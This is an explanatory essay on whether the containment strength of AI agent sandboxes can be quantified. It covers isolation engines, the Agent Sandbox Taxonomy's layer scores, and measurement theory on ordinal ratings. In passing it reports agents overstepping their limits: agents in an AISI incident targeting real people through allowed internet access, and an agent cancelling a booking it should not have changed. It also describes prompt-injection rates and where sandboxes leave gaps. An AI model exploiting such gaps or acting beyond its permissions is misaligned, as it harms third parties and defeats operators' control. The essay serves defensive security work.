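# Can the containment strength of AI agent environments be quantified?

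## How are AI agents contained, and how is that containment rated?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by taking actions, such as writing files, running commands and calling outside services, and uses the results to choose its next step. The agent's environment is the machine where it acts, including the files, network access, tools and credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems) available there. Containment is the set of limits that the environment places on what the agent can affect or send out, whatever the agent tries to do. Most people call a contained environment a sandbox. Developers have released at least two dozen sandboxes for agents, and several groups have started to grade their strength, often with whole numbers on a short scale such as 0 to 4.

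Engineers limit these environments for fairly ordinary reasons. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, lists prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text the agent will read; misuse of a tool that lets someone else run code on the machine; leaks of private data; and malware that gets in when the agent makes up a software package name and installs whatever has that name. None of these requires an agent with bad intentions. The paper's anecdotal evidence suggests that most people who use coding agents run them without a sandbox.

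Better training reduces these risks but does not eliminate them. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, prompt injection succeeded against its model Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in around 5–6% of cases when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. Training makes an agent less likely to do harmful things, but it does not limit what the agent is able to do, as containment can. For example, a computer with no network connection cannot leak a password over the network, whatever the model does.

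*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives a typical list of limits for agents: a restricted view of the file system, bounded network access, control over the settings a program inherits when it starts, and no credentials unless someone grants them explicitly. The paper adds that a sandbox works only if every relevant effect of the agent passes through it.

### Separating the agent's code from the host

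Isolation is the part of containment that separates the agent's code from the host machine. It depends mostly on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, disks and devices. Programs request its services through system calls. Whoever takes over the host's kernel controls everything that runs on it, so it matters a great deal which kernel the agent's code calls and how much of that kernel it can reach. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) tested five products and sorted them into three classes by their isolation engine, the software that separates the code from the host.

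A container is a group of processes that the host's kernel restricts to their own file tree, process list and network. The processes still use the host's kernel, so when Andronchik and Lokhmakov asked for the kernel version from inside Daytona, a container-based product, they got exactly the host's version. An operator can add a filter that refuses certain system calls. According to *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*, a technical blog post, Docker's default filter blocks around 40 to 50 of some 340 calls. This leaves the agent less kernel code to attack, but the remaining calls still run in the host's kernel, where a flaw could let the agent escape the container.

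A user-space kernel (the best-known is gVisor) is an ordinary program that imitates a kernel. The agent's system calls go to this program, which handles many of them itself and makes a smaller range of calls to the real kernel.

A microVM is a small virtual machine that gives the agent its own complete kernel. The processor's virtualization features keep that kernel separate from the host's. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, containers share the host kernel, while code in such a virtual machine cannot reach host processes or files outside the boundaries set for it. The host program that runs the virtual machine is the main part still exposed. Firecracker, which the product E2B runs on, is one such program.

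The usual ranking puts containers at the bottom, user-space kernels in the middle and microVMs at the top. Some measurements fit it. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran the same data-analysis workload in each product, 62 distinct kinds of system call reached the host from the container, 41 from gVisor and 13 from Firecracker. Their second measurement does not fit the ranking. They took 14 kernel features that past attacks had exploited and counted how many were reachable from code in each sandbox. gVisor did best with 5. The container had 11, and the three microVM products had 7 (E2B), 11 and 12 (arrakis). As the two researchers stress, a reachable feature is not the same as a working attack, so the count does not show that arrakis is weaker than a container. It does show that microVM products differ considerably in how their makers set them up.

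### Why a strong boundary is not enough

An agent in an excellent microVM can still send a company's cloud keys to a stranger if it has open internet access and can read the keys. This takes one outgoing request, and the agent doesn't have to attack the kernel or cross the boundary between itself and the host. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, encountered a version of this problem in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, agents used the internet access their testers had allowed to target real people and organisations, without ever leaving their virtual machines.

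Limits on network access do not prevent every unauthorized action either. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, describes an agent that cancelled a gym reservation it should not have changed, through an interface it was allowed to use. Its permissions restricted which service it could call but not whose booking it could change, so no isolation engine, however strong, would have prevented the cancellation.

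This is why people who rate containment tend to rate each layer separately. A layer is one kind of limit, such as compute isolation, network access or credential handling, and an environment can be strong on one layer and unrestricted on another.

A rating also needs a threat model, a statement of who or what might break a limit, with what access and skill, and what the limit should protect. Andronchik and Lokhmakov assume one operator who runs untrusted code on trusted infrastructure. They exclude attacks between customers who share a machine, leaks through the processor's physical behaviour, and live use of unpublished bugs. AISI works with several threat models. Its *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* lists accidental damage to infrastructure by agents as the main current concern. The institute also runs tests that ask agents to try to escape, and it is researching defences against misaligned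 models that might attack their sandboxes unprompted. A plain container may be adequate against an agent that deletes the wrong folder but not against one that searches for flaws in the kernel, so its practical strength depends on the threat model.

### The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy

The most explicit attempt to quantify containment strength is *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project on GitHub. Version 1.0 is labelled "pending community review" and, according to its author's announcement, scores 26 products. The announcement is undated, but Openflows' directory entry, also titled *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, lists the project under 20 May 2026.

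The taxonomy divides containment into seven layers and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4. The project's scoring manual, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines the levels roughly as follows.

| Score | Level | What earns it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing enforces a limit | The agent runs with the user's full rights |
| 1 | Cooperative | A limit exists, but the agent's code can ignore it, opt out or reverse it | A network filter that applies only to programs that choose to use it |
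| 2 | Software-enforced | A separate program enforces the limit; the agent cannot get round it from inside, but the operator can change it | An ordinary container |
| 3 | Kernel-enforced | The operating system's kernel enforces the limit, and not even the operator can loosen it during the session | Kernel rules that deny access to certain files |
| 4 | Structural | Hardware enforces the limit, or the thing at risk is absent from the sandbox | A microVM; a sandbox with no network device |

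For compute isolation, the manual assigns a score of 2 to a plain container, 3 to gVisor or a container with a strict system-call filter, and 4 to a microVM. Each product has a "fingerprint", the string of its strength scores in layer order. A dash means that the product does not address the layer, while a 0 means that it operates there but enforces nothing. The taxonomy also scores granularity, or how finely an operator can adjust each limit, from 0 to 3, and tags the systems each product runs on.

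Four of the published fingerprints serve as examples from here on. E2B runs agents in the cloud, each in a Firecracker microVM. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, scored here with the sandbox it uses on a local machine. nono is a local tool. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes it as combining the access controls in the Linux and macOS kernels with a list of permitted network destinations and a proxy for credentials. Leash, from StrongDM, is the weakest of the four on compute isolation.

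| Layer | What it covers | E2B | Claude Code | nono | Leash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | Separation from the host | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2. Resource limits | Use of processor, memory and disk | 4 | – | – | 0 |
| 3. Filesystem boundary | What the agent can read, write and delete | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4. Network boundary | What it can communicate with | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5. Credential management | Whether it can see secrets | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
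| 6. Action governance | Which operations it may perform | – | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 7. Observability and audit | What record remains of its actions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

These are one project's preliminary scores for version 1.0, and products change. According to the manual, any score based only on documentation and source code is preliminary, and users should not treat such a score card as a security audit.

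Even so, the fingerprints are useful because they show weaknesses that a label such as "uses microVMs" would miss. E2B has the strongest compute isolation of the four, but it scores 1 for credentials because secrets sit in settings the agent can read freely. The project's manual says that a strong sandbox with an open network and raw credentials is the most common arrangement in practice, and calls it "a false sense of security". The claim about frequency is the project's own judgement, but the warning is sound however common the arrangement is.

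The scores are harder to interpret than the rubric suggests because, according to the manual, they combine robustness, reversibility and how far enforcement depends on the agent's cooperation. The announcement describes strength as how hard a limit is to bypass, but by the manual's definition, an agent already cannot bypass a level 2 limit from inside. Level 3 adds enforcement by the kernel and a guarantee that the operator cannot loosen the limit mid-session. That guarantee is useful if, for instance, an agent might talk a tired operator into relaxing a rule, but it is a different property from resistance to attack.

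Level 4 also gives the same rating to environments with different risks. A sandbox with no network device has nothing there to attack, while a microVM still relies on the program that runs it, which may contain bugs. Some language interpreters, which run the agent's code inside an ordinary program on the host, can also earn a 4. The manual warns that a memory bug in such an interpreter would compromise the host and that the risk profile differs from that of a hardware boundary.

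If a protection is off by default, the fingerprint records the score with it on, and if a product has several modes, it records the score for the strongest. The rater describes the gap in a note. Andronchik and Lokhmakov instead tested each product with its default settings. Both choices are defensible, but a fingerprint based on the strongest settings describes what a product can do, and an operator about to deploy an agent needs to know how their particular environment behaves.

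The manual gives no credit for human approval. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Claude Code offers modes ranging from full autonomy to user consent for every tool call. The manual gives such consent a dash under action governance because the person, not the sandbox, supplies the limit. This keeps the definition of containment clear, but two deployments with the same fingerprint can differ in whether a person must approve the agent's tool calls.

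The project includes a small program for checking scores, which runs inside an environment and tests all seven layers. The manual recommends its results over scores based on documentation, but warns that the program can mistake some virtual machines for no isolation and give them a 0 where the rubric calls for a 4. It also cannot detect logs that an operator keeps outside the sandbox.

### Official scales

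Public bodies have built schemes of the same kind. AISI maintains Inspect, an open-source framework for testing what AI models can do, and released a sandboxing toolkit for it on 7 August 2025. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, which keeps the testing software separate from the agent's code. The toolkit offers containers for simple tests, a system for managing many containers in larger tests, and full virtual machines for high-risk work. Its accompanying technical guidance classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model may use and whether it may run code. Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to the host system or compromising that system. Network isolation controls the model's interactions with outside systems, including the internet.

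A grade on this scheme has one part per axis. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite one grade, T0.H2.N2, as the name of their threat model, a single operator with untrusted code on trusted infrastructure. But AISI's axes describe limits on the agent, not the attacker those limits must withstand. AISI's stated purpose is more modest. The guidance is meant to help technical leads and the senior people responsible for a test decide, case by case, which precautions suit the test's risks.

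The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) followed in 2026 with interim advice, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates to 20 August. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the advice has a four-level scale for network restrictions, from unrestricted access to no external network and a locally hosted model, and a similar scale for compute isolation whose highest level is dedicated hardware. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, labels its isolation levels with words instead of numbers. Its *hardening high risk evals*, a page of instructions for its testing platform, includes a setting that keeps a sandbox at the "strict" level but gives it access to every internet domain, so a user who knew only the level would not know that the network was open.

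People already want to use these grades to compare environments, combine scores and decide how much risk a deployment carries. The taxonomy's author promises "apples to apples" comparison, but this has to work for pairs like E2B and nono, each of which scores higher on some layers. Scores can be combined into a single number for a whole environment or, as the taxonomy does for two stacked products, by taking the higher score on each layer. Combining them assumes that a 3 for credentials and a 3 for compute isolation are amounts of the same thing. For decisions about risk, the manual's checklist requires a 4 for compute isolation before an agent runs untrusted code, and accepts a 2 or 3 for code that the operator wrote and reviewed. Such decisions need some link between the score and the harm that might follow, including how likely that harm is. Whether scores from 0 to 4 can support any of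 these uses depends first on whether they give only an order or also meaningful distances between levels.

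## When does a rating count as a measurement?

Numbers have properties that the things they stand for may lack. Sixty is twice thirty, but an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is set by convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* uses this example to introduce measurement theory, the study of when relations among numbers express relations among things. Likewise, if a microVM scores 4 for containment and a container scores 2, it doesn't follow that the microVM is twice as strong, or even that going from 3 to 4 adds as much strength as going from 2 to 3.

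Theorists disagree about what counts as measurement. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, defined it broadly as any assignment of numerals to things according to rules. By that definition, rating a sandbox from 0 to 4 with the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy's rubric is measurement. The physicist Norman Campbell held that putting things in order was not enough to justify using numbers. The label matters little, but people who use ratings need to know which conclusions the numbers support. The representational theory of measurement gives the most precise answer.

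### Two theorems

The theory, which Krantz, Suppes, Luce and colleagues (1971), in *Foundations of Measurement*, developed over three volumes, starts with a set of things and some observable relations among them. Take a collection of rods. Anyone can lay two rods side by side and see which is longer, and can lay two rods end to end to make a longer one. Measuring length means finding a function f that gives each rod a positive number, so that

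- f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when rod a is at least as long as rod b, and
- f(a joined to b) = f(a) + f(b).

Mathematicians call a function that preserves relations in this way a homomorphism. Two rods of the same length get the same number, so the mapping can be many-to-one.

*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) divides the theorist's job into two problems. The first is to justify using numbers at all. A representation theorem does this by proving that at least one suitable way of assigning numbers exists if the observed relations satisfy certain conditions. The second is to determine how much choice remains. A uniqueness theorem does this by describing how all the suitable assignments are related. For the lengths of rods, any two assignments differ only by a positive multiplier, so people can choose the unit, such as inches or centimetres, but nothing else.

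Suppes and Zinnes illustrate the second problem with two sentences about the novelist Stendhal. "Stendhal weighed 150 on September 2, 1839" has no clear meaning without a unit. The claim that Stendhal's weight on a certain day was 1.42 times Jane Austen's needs no unit, because the ratio is the same in pounds and kilograms.

They also insist that the experimenter doesn't get to choose a scale's type. It may be hard to prove that a scale has equal intervals, but whether it does depends on the observed relations and the mathematics. Numbering the levels of a rating scheme 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 doesn't make them equally spaced.

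### Scale types

Stevens classified scales by the changes their numbers can undergo without losing information. Measurement theorists call these changes admissible transformations. The table gives Stevens's four types, plus the absolute scale, which he named later and which is a special case of the ratio scale.

| Scale | What the numbers represent | Admissible transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
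| Nominal | Which things belong to the same class | Any one-to-one relabelling | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Order | Any strictly increasing function | Mohs scale of mineral hardness |
| Interval | Order and the relative size of differences | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | Celsius and Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | All of this, and ratios | x → ax, with a > 0 | Length, mass |
| Absolute | A count or a probability | None | The number of people in a room |

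The more transformations a scale allows, the less information its numbers carry. The mathematician Fred Roberts points out in a textbook that an air-quality scale running from 1 for unhealthy to 5 for excellent could just as well use 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23 (quoted in Larroulet Philippi's *Against Prohibition*).

For a finite set of things, an ordinal scale needs only two conditions. The ordering must be complete, meaning that of any two things, at least one is at least as strong as the other. It must also be transitive, meaning that if a is at least as strong as b, and b is at least as strong as c, then a is at least as strong as c. The representation theorem is then easy to prove by giving each thing a number equal to how many things in the set it is at least as strong as. These numbers reproduce the order. Any strictly increasing function of them does too, which is the uniqueness theorem.

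Mineralogists order minerals on the Mohs scale by testing which ones scratch which. A rater using the taxonomy's rubric instead identifies the mechanism that enforces a limit and records the level the rubric assigns to it, without ever observing that one environment is stronger than another. The order of scores within one layer is necessarily complete and transitive because the scores are whole numbers, but whether it matches an order of strength is an empirical hypothesis. Andronchik and Lokhmakov's count of system calls reaching the host supports this hypothesis for compute isolation, but their count of reachable kernel features gives some reason for doubt, because one microVM did slightly worse on it than a container.

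Ties are another problem. On a true ordinal scale, two environments get the same number only if they are equally strong. The rubric breaks this rule by giving a 4 to both microVMs and some language interpreters, whose risks differ. It is safer to treat each level as a bin. If the hypothesis about order is right, any environment in a higher bin is stronger than any in a lower one, but two environments in the same bin may still differ greatly in strength.

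### Ratio scales and laying things end to end

To say that one thing is twice as strong as another, we need more than an order. The classic source of ratios is concatenation, the joining of two things into one that also has the property. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, list conditions close to those that the mathematician Otto Hölder published in 1901. In terms of rods, they are roughly these:

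- The ordering by length is complete and transitive.
- Joining preserves order: if a is at least as long as b, and c is at least as long as d, then a joined to c is at least as long as b joined to d.
- A joined pair is longer than either rod alone.
- When someone joins three rods, it doesn't matter which two they join first.
- If a is longer than b, some rod is short enough that b joined to it is still shorter than a, or at most equal to it.
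- Enough copies of any rod, laid end to end, will exceed any other rod, however long. This is the Archimedean condition, and it rules out one rod being infinitely longer than another.

These conditions guarantee a ratio scale. For length, we can build one by choosing a short rod as the unit, making many copies, and counting how many laid end to end match the rod being measured. A shorter unit gives a more precise answer. The same procedure works for mass, using a pan balance to compare objects and putting them in the same pan to combine them.

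The nearest equivalent for containment is to put one barrier behind another. If the two barriers are identical and share a flaw, an attacker who knows how to get through the first can get through the second in the same way, so the pair may be hardly stronger than one barrier. That violates the third condition. The taxonomy's rule for stacked products violates it too, because it keeps the higher score on each layer, so any number of 3s stacked together still scores 3. A ruler can't be built from copies that never add up to anything larger. The rule may well be a sensible, cautious way to score stacked products, but it doesn't support the claim that one is "twice as strong" as another.

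Concatenation doesn't have to be physical. Narens and Luce point out that probability fits a modified version of the theory, in which the objects are events, the order is "more likely than", and concatenating two events that cannot both happen means taking "one or the other". So the chance that a boundary fails has this structure, which a level from 0 to 4 lacks, though someone still has to estimate that chance.

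### Interval scales without concatenation

For much of the early twentieth century, many physicists and philosophers thought that measurement from first principles, or fundamental measurement, required concatenation, an operation like laying rods end to end. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its members disagreed for years, mainly about what measurement means. Their final report in 1940 used as an example a loudness scale that Stevens had helped to devise. Loudnesses cannot be combined the way rods can, and according to Narens and Luce, a majority declared fundamental measurement in psychology impossible because it lacked such an operation.

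R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed in 1964 that measurement doesn't require physically adding anything. Their method, additive conjoint measurement, needs only an ordering of things that vary in two respects, such as pairs of sounds, one in each ear, ordered by how loud a person finds them. If the ordering satisfies certain conditions, one can assign numbers to the levels of each factor so that their sums reproduce the ordering, and each factor's numbers form an interval scale.

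Suppose testers compare nine environments that combine three kinds of isolation with three network settings, and rank them by how well they hold up against one fixed threat model. The table below shows invented ranks, from 1 for the weakest to 9 for the strongest.

| | Open network | Approved sites only | No network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| User-space kernel | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| MicroVM | 5 | 7 | 9 |

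The first condition is single cancellation, or independence. If a microVM is rated stronger than a container under one network setting, it must be rated stronger under all of them, and the order of the network settings must be the same in every row. The table meets this condition because the ranks rise along every row and down every column.

Double cancellation is less obvious. Write C, U and M for the value of each kind of isolation, and o, s and n for the value of an open network, approved sites and no network. If the two factors simply add up, the table implies that

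- C + s > U + o, because rank 3 beats rank 2, and
- U + n > M + s, because rank 8 beats rank 7.

When the two inequalities are added, U and s cancel, leaving C + n > M + o. A container with no network should therefore rank above a microVM with an open one, but the table puts the container at rank 4, below the microVM at rank 5. So no set of numbers for isolation and network settings can have sums that reproduce this ranking.

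If those two ranks are swapped, the values 0, 4 and 6 for the three kinds of isolation and 0, 5 and 8 for the network settings reproduce all nine ranks. With these values, moving from a container to a user-space kernel gains twice as much as moving from there to a microVM. The values 0, 20 and 33 for isolation and 0, 30 and 45 for the network fit equally well, but they make the first step only about one and a half times the second. Every solution makes the first step larger, but the ranking doesn't determine by how much.

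A proper interval scale would determine that ratio. To establish one, the theorem Narens and Luce describe requires an Archimedean condition and solvability in addition to the two cancellation conditions. In its strong form, solvability means that a change in one factor can always be matched exactly by some change in the other. Continuous factors such as temperature and pressure may meet this condition, but a factor with three or five levels generally won't, so even a very successful experiment on rating levels might yield only limits on the size of the steps.

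Containment may fail the first condition. Suppose the harm is the theft of a cloud key that the agent can read. With an open network, the kind of isolation hardly matters, because the agent can send the key out. With no network, the agent must first break through the isolation, so its strength matters a great deal. The three kinds of isolation are therefore tied in the open-network column but ranked in the no-network column, which violates single cancellation. Testers could check for this directly, without settling any philosophical question about measurement.

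### Which statements survive relabelling?

Scale types matter because they determine which statements about the numbers are meaningful. Roberts gave the standard definition in 1979, and Open Measure's *Meaningful Statement using Scales* reproduces it. A statement about scale values is meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same whenever another acceptable scale replaces the one in use. A statement can be meaningful in this technical sense and still be false. For example, "I am twice as tall as the Obelisk of Theodosius" is meaningful because it is false in feet, metres and every other unit.

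Suppose two operators, A and B, each run three environments. On one layer, A's environments score 2, 3 and 3, and B's score 1, 2 and 4. If the scores are ordinal, we may replace 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps the order. The table shows how this replacement affects four statements.

| Statement | With scores 0 to 4 | After relabelling | Meaningful on an ordinal scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
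| A's weakest environment scores above B's weakest | 2 against 1: true | 4 against 2: true | Yes |
| A's average is higher than B's | 2.67 against 2.33: true | 6.67 against 7.33: false | No |
| A's median is higher than B's | 3 against 2: true | 8 against 4: true | Yes |
| B's strongest environment is twice as strong as A's weakest | 4 against 2: true | 16 against 4: false | No |

Relabelling the scores doesn't change which of two medians is higher, because each median is the score of the middle environment, and that environment stays the same. With an even number of environments, the median is usually the average of the two middle scores, so relabelling can change the result. Comparing averages would be safe on an interval scale, where a transformation can only stretch or shift all the numbers together. Calling one environment "twice as strong" as another requires a ratio scale.

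Averages of ordinal scores can still be useful. Larroulet Philippi objects to a blanket ban on them because some comparisons come out the same under every relabelling that keeps the order. This happens when one group has first-order stochastic dominance over the other, meaning that the share of its members at or below each level of the scale is never larger than the other group's, and is smaller for at least one level. One example uses the economist Richard Easterlin's figures on happiness in the United States. In the highest income group, 4% called themselves "not very happy" and 41% were at most "fairly happy", against 13% and 68% in the lowest. The richer group therefore has the higher average whatever increasing numbers we give to the answers.

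Even without stochastic dominance, comparing averages may require a weaker assumption than equal intervals. Larroulet Philippi imagines a researcher comparing two groups of four minerals, one with Mohs scores of 1, 2, 3 and 8 and the other with scores of 2, 2, 3 and 3. If the scores are paired in order, the middle two pairs cancel. The first group is then harder on average as long as the distance from 3 to 8 is greater than the distance from 1 to 2. A mineralogist could have good reason to believe this without thinking that all the steps on the scale are equal.

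The same subtraction works for the two operators. A's average is higher if the improvement from level 1 to level 3 is greater than the improvement from level 3 to level 4. Anyone reporting average containment scores could state and defend that assumption, which is much better than averaging without comment or refusing to average. Some readers will still dispute it, because hardware boundaries and missing network devices come in at level 4.

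### The dispute over permissible statistics

Stevens concluded from the classification that researchers may use medians and percentiles for ordinal data but, strictly speaking, not means and standard deviations. Textbooks turned this rule into charts that matched statistical tests to scale types. Stevens was less strict than many of his followers and granted "a kind of pragmatic sanction" for means of ordinal scores, because they often led to fruitful results. He also noted that such means are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

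The best-known attack is Lord's (1953) short comic story, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) retells it. In that retelling, a professor sells shirt numbers to a university's football players, and the first-year students complain that theirs are too low. The professor protests that the numbers are only names. A statistician adds them up anyway, calculates a mean and tests the complaint, remarking that "the numbers don't know where they came from".

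The statistician is right that the mean shirt number can answer whether the professor handed out low numbers, but it would be worthless for judging whether the first-year players are worse at football. Lord's story shows that whether a calculation is legitimate depends on what someone wants to conclude from it, which Stevens's chart of permitted statistics leaves out.

Velleman and Wilkinson illustrate this point with a raffle they attended. The organisers numbered the tickets in order of arrival and drew number 126. One guest checked whether her ticket matched, using the number as a name. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, using it as a count. One of the two men, holding ticket 56, concluded that he had come too early to win, using only the order. The scale type depended on the question and on what people knew about the tickets, not on the numbers alone.

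Velleman and Wilkinson also object that real data seldom fit Stevens's scale types exactly. Tukey gave the example of an instrument whose small calibration errors make its intervals slightly unequal. On a strict reading of Stevens, its data count only as ordinal, and researchers must discard most of what it recorded. Velleman and Wilkinson conclude that restricting statistics by scale type "does not work", since the forbidden methods have often produced useful science. They still see a use for scale types at the end of an analysis, when researchers should ask what kind of scale their conclusion requires and whether the data could plausibly have come from such a scale.

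In *Measured Inference*, Mayo-Wilson (2025) takes a position between the two camps by separating claims about data from claims about the property the data are meant to reflect. Suppose a survey asks employees to rate a company policy from 1 to 7, and men average 3.2 while women average 2.1. A standard test can show that the two sets of answers differ, whatever the type of scale. Concluding that the two groups' attitudes differ in degree requires further assumptions about how answers relate to attitudes.

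An example from memory research shows how badly that step can go wrong. Mayo-Wilson uses it to illustrate an argument by the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus. Between two tests, one group's rate of correct recall falls by about 0.25 and another's by about 0.08. The second group could still have forgotten more, because recall might depend on the underlying strength of memory along a curve that is steep in some places and flat in others. With one such curve, memory strength falls by 0.2 in the first group and 0.3 in the second, even though stronger memory always means better recall.

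"These products average 2.7 on the taxonomy" can be a true statement about the scores, but it doesn't establish how hard the products are to break. Counts on an absolute scale have the same limitation. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's counts of system calls, the container's 62 is nearly five times Firecracker's 13. This doesn't mean that Firecracker is nearly five times as strong, because nobody has shown that strength is inversely proportional to the number of calls.

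### Is a useful procedure enough?

Some defenders of ratings would deny that the scores measure a property separate from the rating procedure. According to operationalism, the procedure for measuring something determines what the term means. The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1927 that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view, containment strength is whatever score the taxonomy's rubric produces, and it makes no sense to ask whether the score is correct.

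This would make rating easy, but it has serious drawbacks. Bridgman accepted that length measured by ruler and length measured by light pulse are strictly two different concepts. By the same reasoning, a score on the taxonomy and a grade on the UK AI Security Institute's axes could never contradict each other, because they would concern different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists related complaints that led most philosophers to give up the view. One is that it makes every measuring procedure automatically reliable, so a rubric that gave a leaky sandbox a 4 would be right by definition.

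It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a score may be useful if it predicts something people care about, even if nobody knows what it represents. Mayo-Wilson allows that recall rates, for example, could be of interest in themselves if they predicted performance on many other tasks. For containment, higher-scoring environments would need to have fewer or less serious failures under a stated threat model. That would justify using the scores even if their theoretical basis stayed obscure. It may be true, but showing it requires evidence about failures, which the rubric's consistency alone does not provide.

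The psychologist Joel Michell made the broader accusation that psychologists in mental testing had assumed attributes such as intelligence were quantities without seriously testing whether they were, and had adopted a definition of measurement loose enough to hide the omission. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied that modern test theory does test the assumption, though indirectly. Researchers build a statistical model that assumes an attribute is quantitative (the Rasch model is a simple one), then check how well people's answers fit it, which gives some evidence for or against the assumption.

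Michell's accusation applies more strongly to containment levels. A rater can apply the taxonomy's rubric perfectly without any evidence that containment strength is a quantity, and a reader who averages the ratings assumes that it is. The psychologists' reply can't yet be used to defend containment levels, because it relies on a model that could fail to fit the data, and a table of definitions makes no testable predictions. Testing the cancellation conditions would be one way to start, since a single well-run experiment with nine environments could refute an additive model.

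A property measured only on an ordinal scale today may still have more structure than an order. Mineral hardness is ordinal on the Mohs scale because the scratch test shows only which mineral is harder. Other methods, including those of Brinell, Vickers and Knoop, put hardness on ratio scales, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. The improvement came from changing the test rather than renumbering the old test's results.

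## Can two agent environments be ranked?

Ranking environments by how strongly they contain an agent requires an ordering in which every pair can be compared. Whole-number scores provide this within a single layer but not across layers, because an environment can hide passwords well and still run the agent in an ordinary container. The security field also has no widely accepted, unambiguous definition of what makes one system more secure than another, according to *Formal approach to security metrics*.

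### Dominance between fingerprints

The least controversial rule is dominance. One environment dominates another if it is at least as strong on every layer and stronger on at least one. The rule doesn't require weighting the layers, and it uses only the order of the scores, so relabelling them in the same order doesn't change the result. It assumes that strengthening one layer never weakens the environment as a whole. This is usually true, but an added component such as a credential proxy might contain a flaw of its own.

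The table applies the rule to the four fingerprints from *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*. A dash counts as a 0 (no coverage), following the convention for combining products in the project's manual, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*.

| Pair | Layers where the first scores higher | Layers where the second scores higher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| nono and Claude Code | 5, 6, 7 | None | nono dominates |
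| Claude Code and Leash | 1, 3, 4 | None | Claude Code dominates |
| nono and Leash | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | None | nono dominates |
| E2B and nono | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | Neither dominates |
| E2B and Claude Code | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 6, 7 | Neither dominates |
| E2B and Leash | 1, 2, 3 | 6, 7 | Neither dominates |

Dominance ranks three of the six pairs, none of which includes E2B. E2B is ahead of all the others on compute isolation, resource limits and the filesystem, and behind all of them on action governance and audit. More precise scores wouldn't make E2B rankable by dominance, since it would still be ahead on some layers and behind on others.

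Products with the same score may still differ in strength, so the three results are not equally reliable. nono and Claude Code tie at 3 on compute isolation, the filesystem and the network, and a hidden difference on any of these could put Claude Code ahead there. Claude Code and Leash have the same problem, since they tie on credentials, action governance and audit. Only the ranking of nono above Leash avoids it, because nono scores higher on six layers and neither product limits resources at all.

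The full fingerprints also include granularity, or how finely an operator can adjust each limit. If dominance also requires granularity to be at least as high, it ranks none of the six pairs. For example, nono's action governance is stronger than Claude Code's but coarser, and Leash has finer network control than either. One reason to count granularity is that coarse permissions let an agent cancel the wrong gym reservation in the case CoSAI describes. But a coarse limit can still be strong. A sandbox with no network device gets a 4 for strength and only a 1 for granularity.

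Adding detail to a scheme generally makes dominance rarer. Suppose two environments never tie, and a fair coin toss decides which is stronger on each of seven layers. One dominates the other only if all seven tosses favor the same environment, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 64. Dominance is more common among real products because their scores often tie and tend to rise together, but each new layer is another chance for the otherwise weaker product to score higher.

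### Five products on one server

Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran their five products on a single physical server, with the same version of Linux and default settings. They compared the products on six axes: exposure of the host kernel, leaks of information about the host, room for extra hardening, published vulnerabilities, the arrival of fixes, and fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to find bugs. They drew most of the evidence for the first three axes from tests on running sandboxes, and took the rest of their evidence from public records.

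The table gives their main results as of May 2026. The vulnerability counts cover 24 months and are for the isolation engine each product uses.

| | arrakis | E2B | microsandbox | gVisor | Daytona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine class | MicroVM | MicroVM | MicroVM | User-space kernel | Container |
| Kinds of system call reaching the host, light workload | 5 | 13 | 22 | 33 | 57 |
| The same, heavier workload | 8 | 13 | 25 | 41 | 62 |
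| Risky kernel features reachable, of 14 | 12 | 7 | 11 | 5 | 11 |
| Device entries visible inside | 170 | 128 | 116 | 15 | 268 |
| Host details leaked, of 28 checks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Linux hardening measures on by default, of 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Measures an operator can't add without editing the product's source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Published engine vulnerabilities | 2 | 2 | 0 (unranked) | 3 | 4 |
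| Of these, ones that could cross the boundary to the host | 1 | 2 | 0 (unranked) | 0 | 4 |
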